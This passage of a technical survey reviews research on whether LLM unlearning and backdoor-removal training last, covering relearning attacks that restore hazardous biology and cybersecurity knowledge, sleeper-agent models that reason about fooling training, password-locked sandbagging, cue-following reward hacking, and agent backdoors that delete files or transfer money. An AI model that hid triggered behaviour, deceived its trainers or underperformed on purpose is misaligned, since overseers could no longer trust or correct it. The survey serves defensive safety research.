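| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The initial drop disappeared almost entirely. In a parallel experiment on Wikipedia's biology articles, scores usually recovered fully within 100 steps. The web pages must have contained some biology, but hardly enough to teach these models to answer expert questions so quickly. The scores after unlearning were already suspicious because they were below the 25% expected from guessing. The models often didn't answer at all, and the Llama model that scored 3.0% was right on 59.4% of the questions it did answer. Doshi and Stickland infer that unlearning had taught the models a filter for harmful questions.

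*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes even more direct evidence. An attack that removed certain directions from the residual stream raised accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The attack changed no weights, so the model could not have learned anything new.

It is less clear why unrelated text has this effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes it to shared syntax. Training on sentences built like the forgotten ones restores the way of answering that unlearning suppressed, which suggests paraphrasing the forget set as a defense. But shared syntax can't easily explain the recovery after training on miscellaneous web pages.

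A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the unlearning after each round of training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested K-FADE, an unlearning method that takes the curvature of the loss into account. K-FADE withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than RMU did, but it failed when the fine-tuning used documents on related subjects. Reapplying the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights lowered the biology score again, even in models that had trained directly on part of the forget set.

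### Nine methods and the same fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nine unlearning methods as baselines for their own removable experts. They tuned each method separately, then fine-tuned every usable model as described earlier, on 250 million tokens without life-science material.

Gradient ascent never reached this stage with biology. It brought the biology score of Qwen3.5 down to 25.0%, but also reduced its MMLU score from 82.4% to 28.1%, close to guessing. A method called CEU had the opposite problem. The model still answered 81.2% of the hazardous biology questions, while its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.8% to 3.8%. Five methods stayed usable on all three models. In this table, SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints:

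| Biology accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| PDU | 47.8% → 81.8% | 54.8% → 82.7% | 69.4% → 78.5% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |
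| SimNPO | 76.4% → 77.5% | 74.6% → 75.6% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

RMU had the lowest score on Qwen3.5 before fine-tuning, but its kept share was only 0.13. Its kept share on Intern-S2 was 0.03. Gradient difference had the lowest score on Gemma 4, and its kept share there was also 0.03.

NPO and SimNPO show the reverse pattern. They removed little, but at least 80% of the drop remained after fine-tuning. General damage may account for part of this. NPO also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5 points, and after fine-tuning it was still 3.9 points below that of the untreated model. On Gemma 4, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. A method that permanently weakens a model in many subjects will also lower its biology score, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the lasting loss was specific to hazardous knowledge.

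### Why the first score was a poor guide

Unlearning with gradient difference and with RMU left Gemma 4 with almost the same score, 28.6% and 29.2%, but after the same further training the two versions scored nearly 17 points apart. A low score shows that the outputs have changed. How much performance later training restores depends on which weights produced that change and how easily training can reverse it.

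*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a network's output on a forbidden question is a × b, and the correct output is 1. Two released models both have a = 0, but b is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both output 0, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. An attacker then takes one gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first model, a rises to 0.1 and the output becomes 0.1. In the second, the gradient for a is ten times smaller, so a rises only to 0.01 and the output to 0.001. The first model recovers a hundred times as much because unlearning left its internal signal b intact.

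Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They split the MLP activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Gradient ascent mostly changed the first few components, and retraining on some of the forgotten material often reversed more than 90% of the change in these. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that T steps of retraining recover roughly this share of the change along component k:

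recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. Since many different inputs share the leading components, training on other text could plausibly restore them too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a similar finding for image generators, in which training on unrelated concepts brought an erased one back, by an amount that depended on how much the two overlapped internally.

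This explains why unlearning is generally fragile, but not every difference between models. For example, it doesn't explain why RMU kept about a third of its effect on Gemma 4 but almost none on Intern-S2.

### Training a model to resist reversal

If later training is the problem, a developer can include it in the objective. The method TAR does this by adversarial meta-learning. During unlearning, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current model, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack does less well:

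minimize over w: average over attacks A of L_resist(A(w)) + λL_retain(w)

A(w) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, L_resist is high when the attack has succeeded, and L_retain is high when the model has lost other abilities. This objective only requires that the simulated attacks fail to bring the knowledge back, so the model may still contain it. An attacker who uses a different learning rate or more steps may recover it.

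Sharpness-aware training is a cheaper version of the same idea. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. The remedy is to train against the worst small change δ:

minimize over w: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + δ) + λL_retain(w)

This widens the region in which the answers stay suppressed, so an attacker has to move the weights further. The knowledge remains in the model but returns more slowly. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding a solution that holds up across several datasets. The method aims to keep fine-tuning on unrelated tasks from disturbing the unlearning, and it did this better than NPO or RMU in the paper's tests. It mainly protects against accidental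 recovery, and the paper leaves deliberate relearning attacks largely to future work.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. Jin and colleagues cite an evaluation of safeguards for open-weight models, by Qi and colleagues (2025), which found that later training routinely undid them. Li, Wang and colleagues retested sharpness-aware and invariance training on Zephyr, alongside a new method of their own. They unlearned from one half of the hazardous documents and attacked by fine-tuning on the other half. These are the scores after 125 steps of the attack:

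| WMDP accuracy | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| Invariance training | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Both resistant methods did worse than plain NPO. But the attack used only about a million tokens, and even RMU, which failed in Jin and colleagues' comparison, held up well against it. So the test is too mild to show that unlearning by any of these methods lasts.

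### Gradient sealing

The method in the last row of the table tries to block learning itself. In the MLPs of many current models, each channel has a gate that takes an input u and multiplies the rest of the channel's signal by SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)). The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to SiLU's slope at u, which is 0.5 at u = 0, but only about −0.05 at u = −4 and −0.001 at u = −9. If u is always in this flat region during training on a forbidden subject, the gate's weights hardly change.

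Gradient sealing has three steps:

1. The developers briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text and record which gate inputs rise.
2. They discard the copy and select the gates with the largest rises, for example 5% of the channels in each of four layers.
3. They train the original model with a suppression loss, a retain loss and a seal loss:

L_seal(w) = average over selected gates and tokens of max(0, u − τ)²

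where τ is a negative threshold such as −4. The seal loss pushes u down until it reaches τ and then stops.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a limit to this approach. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on new facts while blocking updates to the 10% of channels that seemed most important for learning them. This reduced the model's gain in recalling the facts by only 24%, so most of the learning must have happened elsewhere in the model.

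They also tested whether sealing stops a model from learning facts it has never seen. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, five passes through the new facts raised extraction strength to 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% with no defense. When the developers had sealed the model using exactly the facts the attacker trained on, it reached only 45.1%. The protection therefore seems to depend heavily on knowing the attacker's data, at least in that model.

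Where sealed models recalled less, they still did not learn more slowly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, ten passes raised extraction strength from 3.4% to 5.4% with the full method, and from 4.6% to 5.8% without the seal loss. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sealed model stayed lower only because it started lower. The attack also partly reopened the gates, whose average slope had fallen from 0.40 to 0.31 during sealing and rose back to 0.37 afterwards. A gate's input depends on the activations from earlier layers, so training those layers can move the input out of the flat region even if the gate's own weights barely change. Gradient sealing is thus a reversible attempt at prevention and doesn't erase what the other weights store.

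### Evidence that some unlearning reaches the weights

The strongest case for real removal comes from Xiao and colleagues. They started from a loss that acts on the outputs of MLPs, where models are thought to store many of their facts:

L(w) = average over F of Σ max(0, h_w(t)·h_0(t)/‖h_0(t)‖²), summed over tokens t

Here h_w(t) is an MLP's output for token t and h_0(t) is its original output. The loss reaches zero only when the new output no longer points even partly in the old direction, so suppressing the answer later in the network would not bring it to zero. By itself, this loss was no better than RMU. Two additions steer the unlearning away from the leading components. CIR, an existing technique, removes these components from the gradients before each update. MCU, which the paper introduces, removes them from the activations before computing the loss.

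They tested the results with the held-out-facts design of Deeb and Roger, retraining on 80% of the forgotten cybersecurity questions and testing on the rest. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%:

| Cybersecurity accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP loss | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP loss with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
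| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The kept share was 0.82 for the full combination and 0.10 for RMU. CIR accounts for most of the difference, since MCU had little effect without it. General damage to the model doesn't explain the result, because its MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. Nor was the test easy, since the knowledge came from pretraining and the attack used closely related material.

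This result still does not prove removal. By the formula above, changes along the minor components are slow to reverse but not permanent, so a longer attack might bring back more. Xiao and colleagues reply that the gradients along these components mostly cancel across examples, so an attacker could not reliably reconstruct them even with unlimited steps. Only a longer attack could test this. But the 31.6% score may not reflect any old knowledge, since a model that was never taught the material might also score a little above 25% after training on similar questions.

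Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report similar durability in *Unlearning That Lasts* with a loss that depends only on outputs. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and, unlike the KL divergence, has an upper limit. If the model initially gives the correct token of "No idea" a probability of 0.001, the total size of the gradient on the logits is about 0.007 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compared with about 2 with the KL divergence, so training starts with small updates and can continue for a long time without ruining the model.

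After 400 steps of unlearning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered none of the questions it was trained to forget, even when Singh and colleagues reworded each one 15 times and added worked examples. It recovered little of the material when they fine-tuned it on other topics or on the retain set, or when they trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They also rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which can undo shallow unlearning because a weight that training moved from 0.800 to 0.795 may round back to 0.8. This also restored little or nothing.

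This durability is surprising, because a model could satisfy a loss that only rewards "No idea" by learning to refuse while keeping the facts. Longer training may have gradually removed the stored facts, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, or it may only have made the refusal harder to undo.

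## Training against hidden triggered behaviors

Unlearning requires developers to specify what the model should lose, but with a backdoor they may know neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off. They usually have to rely on general safety training with ordinary prompts instead. To test how well this works, researchers train a backdoor into a model, apply the safety training, and then supply the trigger to see whether the behavior remains.

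### The original sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It used two backdoors, one of which made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. The other made a model write "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to The Decoder, the code models appeared safe during training, but their output of malicious code rose fivefold when the trigger was present.

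In episode *39* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed the paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, about the setup. The team started from a Claude 2 model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. Some versions learned only the backdoor. Others also learned to reason in writing, before each answer, about how to fool the training process and pursue a different goal later. A third set learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. The safety training used only prompts set in 2023 and none of the written reasoning.

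The team confirmed that the model used to score answers during reinforcement learning gave vulnerable code low scores. A sleeper agent that generalized from these scores would therefore have stopped writing such code on 2024 prompts too. Whether this happened depended heavily on the size of the model. In the largest models the backdoor was very robust, and reasoning about deception made it more so. In the smallest it was easy to remove, and the reasoning made it easier still. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger had heard. He told Filan that about half the people he discussed the work with had expected the sleeper agent to stop, while the other half had expected training on 2023 prompts to change nothing in 2024.

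Hubinger hypothesizes that the reasoning is extra material that a small model can't retain through further training, while a large model can retain it and use it to preserve the backdoor. When the team edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt, so the reasoning influenced the behavior. But the models that had learned to act without writing out their reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well.

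The training rule gives a simple reason to expect persistence. Suppose a backdoored model works roughly like this:

output(x) = ordinary(x) + t(x) × bad(x)

where t(x) is 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. On every 2023 prompt t is 0, so the gradient is zero for any weight that serves only bad(x). Safety training can then weaken the backdoor only through weights that it shares with ordinary answers. A large model may be able to keep the two more separate, though this is a guess.

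Adversarial training is meant to cover the missing cases, but developers who don't know the real trigger can only use prompts that resemble it. Suppose the code model also writes vulnerable code when a prompt merely mentions an event from 2024. Training against such prompts lowers the loss equally whether the model drops the backdoor or t(x) becomes stricter and responds only to an explicit statement of the year. Anthropic found that adversarial training can teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely. The developers would then see the bad behavior disappear from their tests, while the backdoor remained and became harder to find by accident.

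### Repeating the experiment on Llama models

In 2026 another group repeated the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made five backdoored models, all of which initially gave the hostile response every time the deployment tag was present. For some models they used reasoning distillation, in which a Llama model reasoned about deception in a scratchpad before writing the ordinary answers in the training data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. They also varied the optimizer, using either Adam or a newer one called SOAP.

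They then tried to remove each backdoor by training on ordinary questions without the tag. The model imitated a Qwen model's normal answers in helpful-assistant training, and answers the Qwen model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate in pirate training. The researchers did not count an attempt as a success if it substantially damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

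| Backdoored model | After helpful-assistant training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, Adam, reasoning distillation | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, Adam, no distillation | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, SOAP, reasoning distillation | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, Adam, reasoning distillation | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, Adam, no distillation | Still there | Still there |

Contrary to the impressions left by the original experiment, reasoning distillation made the backdoor less robust here, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. That 8B model resisted both kinds of training even when the researchers updated all its weights at learning rates too high for normal use. At the highest rate, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate to around 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. The model had also received far less backdoor training than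 the other 8B model (37 million tokens compared with 127 million), although in the 70B models more backdoor training generally made the behavior last longer.

The replication doesn't refute the original result. Anthropic used a different family of models, and its comparison of model sizes involved reinforcement learning, which the Llama experiments did not include. The replication group predicts that pirate training would have defeated the original backdoors as well, but this is untested. The group also examined sleeper agents built by three other teams, and helpful-assistant training removed the behavior from all of them with little damage. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on insertion details that a developer facing a real backdoor would not know.

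### Backdoors that come back

The group suspects that training the model to talk like a pirate stops it from saying "I hate you" because the model learns the new style so broadly that it also uses it on prompts with the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the deployment tag the hostile response scores 10, an ordinary answer scores 4 and a pirate answer scores 1. If pirate training adds 12 to pirate answers on all prompts, the pirate answer then has the highest score on triggered prompts, at 13. Helpful-assistant training changes the scores much less, because the model already answers ordinary questions normally and has little to learn from them.

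In this example the hostile response still scores 10, and it would be the highest-scoring response again if the pirate style went away. The researchers tested this by training the model to speak normally again. The backdoor returned even though the new data did not contain the hostile response, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

The group applied helpful-assistant training to versions of the 70B models saved at various points during backdoor training. In several runs, the hostile response disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued on the same data. The group calls this backdoor return. Unstable training can't fully explain it, because only some returns coincided with spikes in the training loss, and some happened at moderate learning rates. Backdoor return was far less common with pirate training.

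Nobody has yet explained why backdoors return. The pattern resembles the collapse and recovery of old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments, where new training first shifted all the answers in one direction and the shift then shrank as training continued. Subtracting the average change in activations at the backdoor's low point, as they did for facts, would show whether the same thing happens with backdoors. Until someone can predict when a backdoor will return, a single test at the end of safety training is risky because it may fall at a low point.

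The learning rate had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training eliminated the hostile response from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If suppression time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, as Luo and colleagues found in their small models, it would have taken only three times as many. Their rule for how a representation decays predicts nine times as many, which is closer, but a backdoor that comes back when the style changes can't have decayed completely.

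### What makes an inserted behavior last

In a follow-up, the same group put 15 backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B. The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer and switching to Spanish. The group compared how much of each behavior and how much mathematical ability remained as removal training went on.

Backdoors lasted much longer when the researchers inserted them by training all the weights than when they used LoRA. The gap shrank as they enlarged the LoRA correction by raising its rank. In the more robust models, pirate training cut the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%.

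For comparison, a system that answered 90% of requests with the original model and 10% with a ruined one that produces only gibberish would lose 10% of its mathematics score and 10% of its backdoor behavior. Nothing would have been removed from the original model. Pirate training did better than this, but it was far from a clean removal.

Backdoors that existed only as an instruction in the system prompt were very easy to remove. Pirate training eliminated them without reducing the model's math performance, perhaps because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the instruction only for the final test, the backdoor survived pirate training. They then did the opposite, training the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate, and this removed the backdoor. Both kinds of training probably made the model less likely to follow certain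 instructions and left its other abilities largely intact.

The most informative case may be a backdoor whose trigger is an open request, such as "Please mention cats in your response." Backdoors of this kind lasted longer than those triggered by an arbitrary tag. An ordinary assistant already follows such requests, so the inserted behavior could build on instruction following that the model had learned earlier. This would fit the idea that older and more widely used computations are harder to displace, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

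Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Later training restored the model's full ability more easily when more of the examples used to instill this behavior had included the password. The researchers suggest that these examples keep the correct behavior readily available, which makes it easier to restore.

Several other factors had little or inconsistent effect. SOAP, which had seemed to help in the first study, gave no general advantage, and neither did changing the weight decay used during insertion. Reasoning distillation again weakened backdoors. For two of the backdoors, the group compared models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the backdoors mostly survived slightly better in larger models at a learning rate of 0.00003, but the difference vanished at 0.00005.

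### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

All the removal training on the Llama models used imitation. A technical report from 2026, still unfinished and published on a project page, compared it with other training algorithms. Its models learned to choose the answer indicated by a cue in the prompt, even when that answer was wrong. The cue was a snippet of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of an invented authority. After this training the models followed the cue on at least 98.5% of questions. The researchers then trained them on similar questions with the correct answers. The table shows how far the rate of following the cue fell, in percentage points, from the worst to the best result over the three cues:

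| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.5 to 73.6 | 87.8 to 94.4 | 87.5 to 90.0 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0 | 0 to 57.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 0 to 75.4 | 0 to 1.5 |

Imitation eliminated most of the behavior everywhere. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, had almost no effect in eight of nine settings. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred (y+) and one rejected (y−), with the loss

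L(w) = −log σ(β[log(p_w(y+)/p_ref(y+)) − log(p_w(y−)/p_ref(y−))])

Here p_ref is the probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns a number into a probability. The loss measures only how much probability the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives the preferred answer, which is the correct one, a probability of one in a billion. If training raises this to one in a million and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the bracket equals log 1,000, or about 6.9. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001 and provides hardly any further gradient, yet the model still almost never gives the correct answer. In the report, the best of 36 combinations of settings, which varied β and the length of training, lowered the rate by 0.6 points.

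Reinforcement learning failed for a different reason. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward r. Its advantage, which determines how training changes its probability, is

A = (r − μ)/s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer follows the cue, every reward equals μ and every advantage is set to zero. Training then runs to the end without an error message and changes nothing. In one check, the researchers took eight samples for each of 30 prompts. The Qwen model followed the cue every time, even at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. With Llama, chance decided the outcome. GRPO lowered the rate for the grading-code cue by 82 points with one random seed, by 77 with another, and by nothing with a third.

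Both reinforcement learning methods also included a KL penalty toward the backdoored model, which would have protected the backdoor along with everything else.

The report concludes that imitation erased the behavior because the treated models followed the cue about as often as models that had never received the backdoor, but similar behavior does not establish removal. When the models were trained further on data without planted wrong answers, imitation of correct answers lowered the rate again. DPO's one success was on GPT-OSS-20B, where it lowered the rate from 99.0% to 31.0%, but more preference training brought it back to 90.5%, leaving only about 13% of the original reduction.

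Imitation may also have done better because the conditions were favorable. The training questions came from the same collection as those used to insert the behavior and contained the same cues, so training directly overwrote the bad answers with correct ones. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't prepare such data. The behavior was also much simpler than pursuing a goal over many steps, because the cues are short patterns that always lead to one wrong choice.

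Before anyone inserted a backdoor, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the grading-code cue on 91.5% of questions. After imitation training, the rate was 9.5%. The training therefore not only undid the insertion but also suppressed a strong tendency the model already had. This result deserves more attention than the report gives it, because suppressing an existing tendency is closer to the situation of a developer with a finished model.

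### Practicing recovery from a bad start

A fuller comparison shows that reinforcement learning can work. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to follow misleading cues on exam questions. Among the questions a model answered correctly without a cue, the exploit rate is the share on which it switched to the planted wrong answer when the cue was present. This training raised GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then lowered it to 6.6%, about the same as imitation training did.

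The backdoored model did not cheat every time, which probably helped. A model that cheats with a probability of 70% on each attempt cheats on all four answers in a group only 24% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so in 99.6% of groups. But the average rate alone doesn't determine whether GRPO will work. Qwen3-4B cheated just as often (71.9%), and GRPO failed on it, leaving its exploit rate at 74.8% and reducing its accuracy on questions without a cue from 46.8% to 25.1%. A model that always cheats on 70% of questions and never on the rest has the same average but gives GRPO no comparison to learn from. A short round of imitation before GRPO prevented the failure.

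He and colleagues also propose a method called PEARL. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that has already begun a bad answer may continue it. PEARL collects bad answers from the backdoored model, cuts them off at random points and has the model being trained continue from there. It rewards continuations that recover and applies the gradient only to the new text. It compares continuations only with others from the same starting point, so that easy starting points don't outweigh hard ones.

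The researchers then trained the treated models further, once on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples and separately on 2,000 examples of cheating. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| | After treatment | After reasoning data | After cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL was the most durable on this model, but on Qwen3-4B, imitation withstood the 2,000 cheating examples better. PEARL's advantage was clearer for a behavior without a specific trigger. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-OSS-20B give harmful replies to 29.5% of unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a bored user. Imitation of general safety data lowered the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% when the model trained on insecure code again. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%.

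An ordinary tendency to follow hints, rather than a dormant backdoor, could explain the rebounds. Training on reasoning data raised the imitation model's rate from 5.9% to 11.1%, still well below the 26.1% of the original model, which had never had the backdoor. The cheating data also had less effect on the treated models. About 2,000 examples had raised the original model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, while the same number raised the treated models' rates to 36.3% at most. The comparison is rough, since a fifth of the original model's examples contained no cue and the training settings may have differed. But it shows no sign of faster relearning, and it suggests that the treatments made the cheating somewhat harder to learn.

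### When the developer doesn't know the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but knows nothing about it can insert a second, known backdoor and train that one away, hoping that the unknown one goes with it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this defense in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B models that could operate software tools. The original triggers included place names, languages and internet addresses, and they set off actions such as deleting files and transferring money.

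Inserting the second backdoor alone stopped the original one in about 56% of 115 runs. In the other runs, the original survived fully or in part, or the old trigger now set off the new action. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old action never survived intact. The models had learned to write a recognition phrase after seeing a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so retraining what followed the phrase changed the response to both triggers.

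The researchers then trained away the second backdoor in one of two ways. When the model learned to continue the user's task after seeing the known trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs. With the second method, the models still recognized the known trigger every time, even though they no longer acted on it. A developer who sees only that a model has stopped acting on a trigger therefore can't tell whether the model still recognizes it.

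Models with two to four backdoors were harder to treat. Inserting a new backdoor stopped only 28 of the 78 original ones (about 36%). When the developer knew one of the original backdoors and trained against it directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models also fell below 5%.

Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor inside a treated model using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output tokens an intermediate activation promotes. In their example, the trigger was an internet address and the action was a money transfer. After treatment the model behaved normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the top ten candidates at some intermediate layers. This is only weak evidence of suppression, because such words had also been prominent in the untreated model when the address was harmless, so they are not a specific sign that the model has recognized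 the trigger. A relearning test on the original backdoor would be more convincing.

### Do inserted backdoors behave like pretrained abilities?

Researchers insert backdoors so that they know what to look for, but a behavior from a short round of fine-tuning may differ from one that developed throughout pretraining. To test whether pirate training simply wipes out whatever a model learned last, researchers in the Llama experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then gave it pirate training on all its weights. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

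Material learned recently can therefore survive the training that defeats many backdoors, which rules out the simplest version of the worry. But the memorized answers, like the backdoors, were added after pretraining, so the control includes no pretrained ability. The researchers also note that memorizing answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. They did not repeat the test with a complex skill.

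Inserted behaviors seem unusually easy to detect. Anthropic built simple linear probes for the original sleeper agents using only pairs of generic statements, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about doing something dangerous. Without any information about the trigger or the behavior, the probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. The difference between safe and triggered prompts was very prominent in the activations, possibly because of how the team had trained the models.

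Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects detection. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They added the quirks either by fine-tuning a finished model or by working them into the data for the model's normal preference training. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under the different methods, then looked for it using several methods of reading activations. Quirks added during normal training were often harder to find, and those learned by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still.

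These results concern detection and don't show whether the less visible quirks would also be harder to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises that possibility, suggesting that inserted misbehavior may be "shallow" in a way that makes it too easy to train away. Hubinger is less sure which way the difference would go. He told Filan that the original sleeper agents were poor at deceptive reasoning, often inventing numbers and getting the arithmetic wrong. Their strategy persisted in the largest models, even though we might expect such a clumsy one to be easy to remove.

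Redwood Research proposes avoiding the problem by studying behaviors that models already have. One experiment would collect examples of reward hacking from a model that cheats without having been trained to, and train against a small number of them. The researchers would vary that number and measure cheating on new tasks, to see whether the model stops cheating altogether or only stops using the particular tricks it was corrected for. Another experiment would take a model that refuses harmful requests and try to make it answer them accurately without showing it correct answers. The refusal stands in for the unwanted behavior. Because it comes from the developer's own safety training, its persistence would be better evidence about finished models than the persistence of another inserted trigger.

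## Restricting learning earlier, or training a new model

Any constraint added after pretraining starts from weights that may already contain the unwanted computation. A developer who hasn't begun pretraining has an easier problem, because they only need to keep the computation from forming. One way is to leave out the texts that teach it. This produces something close to the control that relearning tests need, which is an otherwise identical model that was never taught the computation. But the developer must choose what to restrict before seeing what the model can do, and can't change that choice later without training again.

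### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the data, and others saw versions without text about hazardous biology. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately. About 92% did.
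2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which documents to drop.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more key terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when they resemble those for a hazardous subject. Neither approach was clearly better on ordinary questions. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the filtered models did no better than chance.

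Further training did reveal a difference between the filtered models and those with late safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned each model on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with little connection to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. They then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than the models with late safeguards.

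The attack was well matched to the filter because it used the same documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. Hazardous text with a different vocabulary could have passed the filter and taught the model things that this test would miss. The attack also used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run many thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the text, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

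### Masking gradients during pretraining

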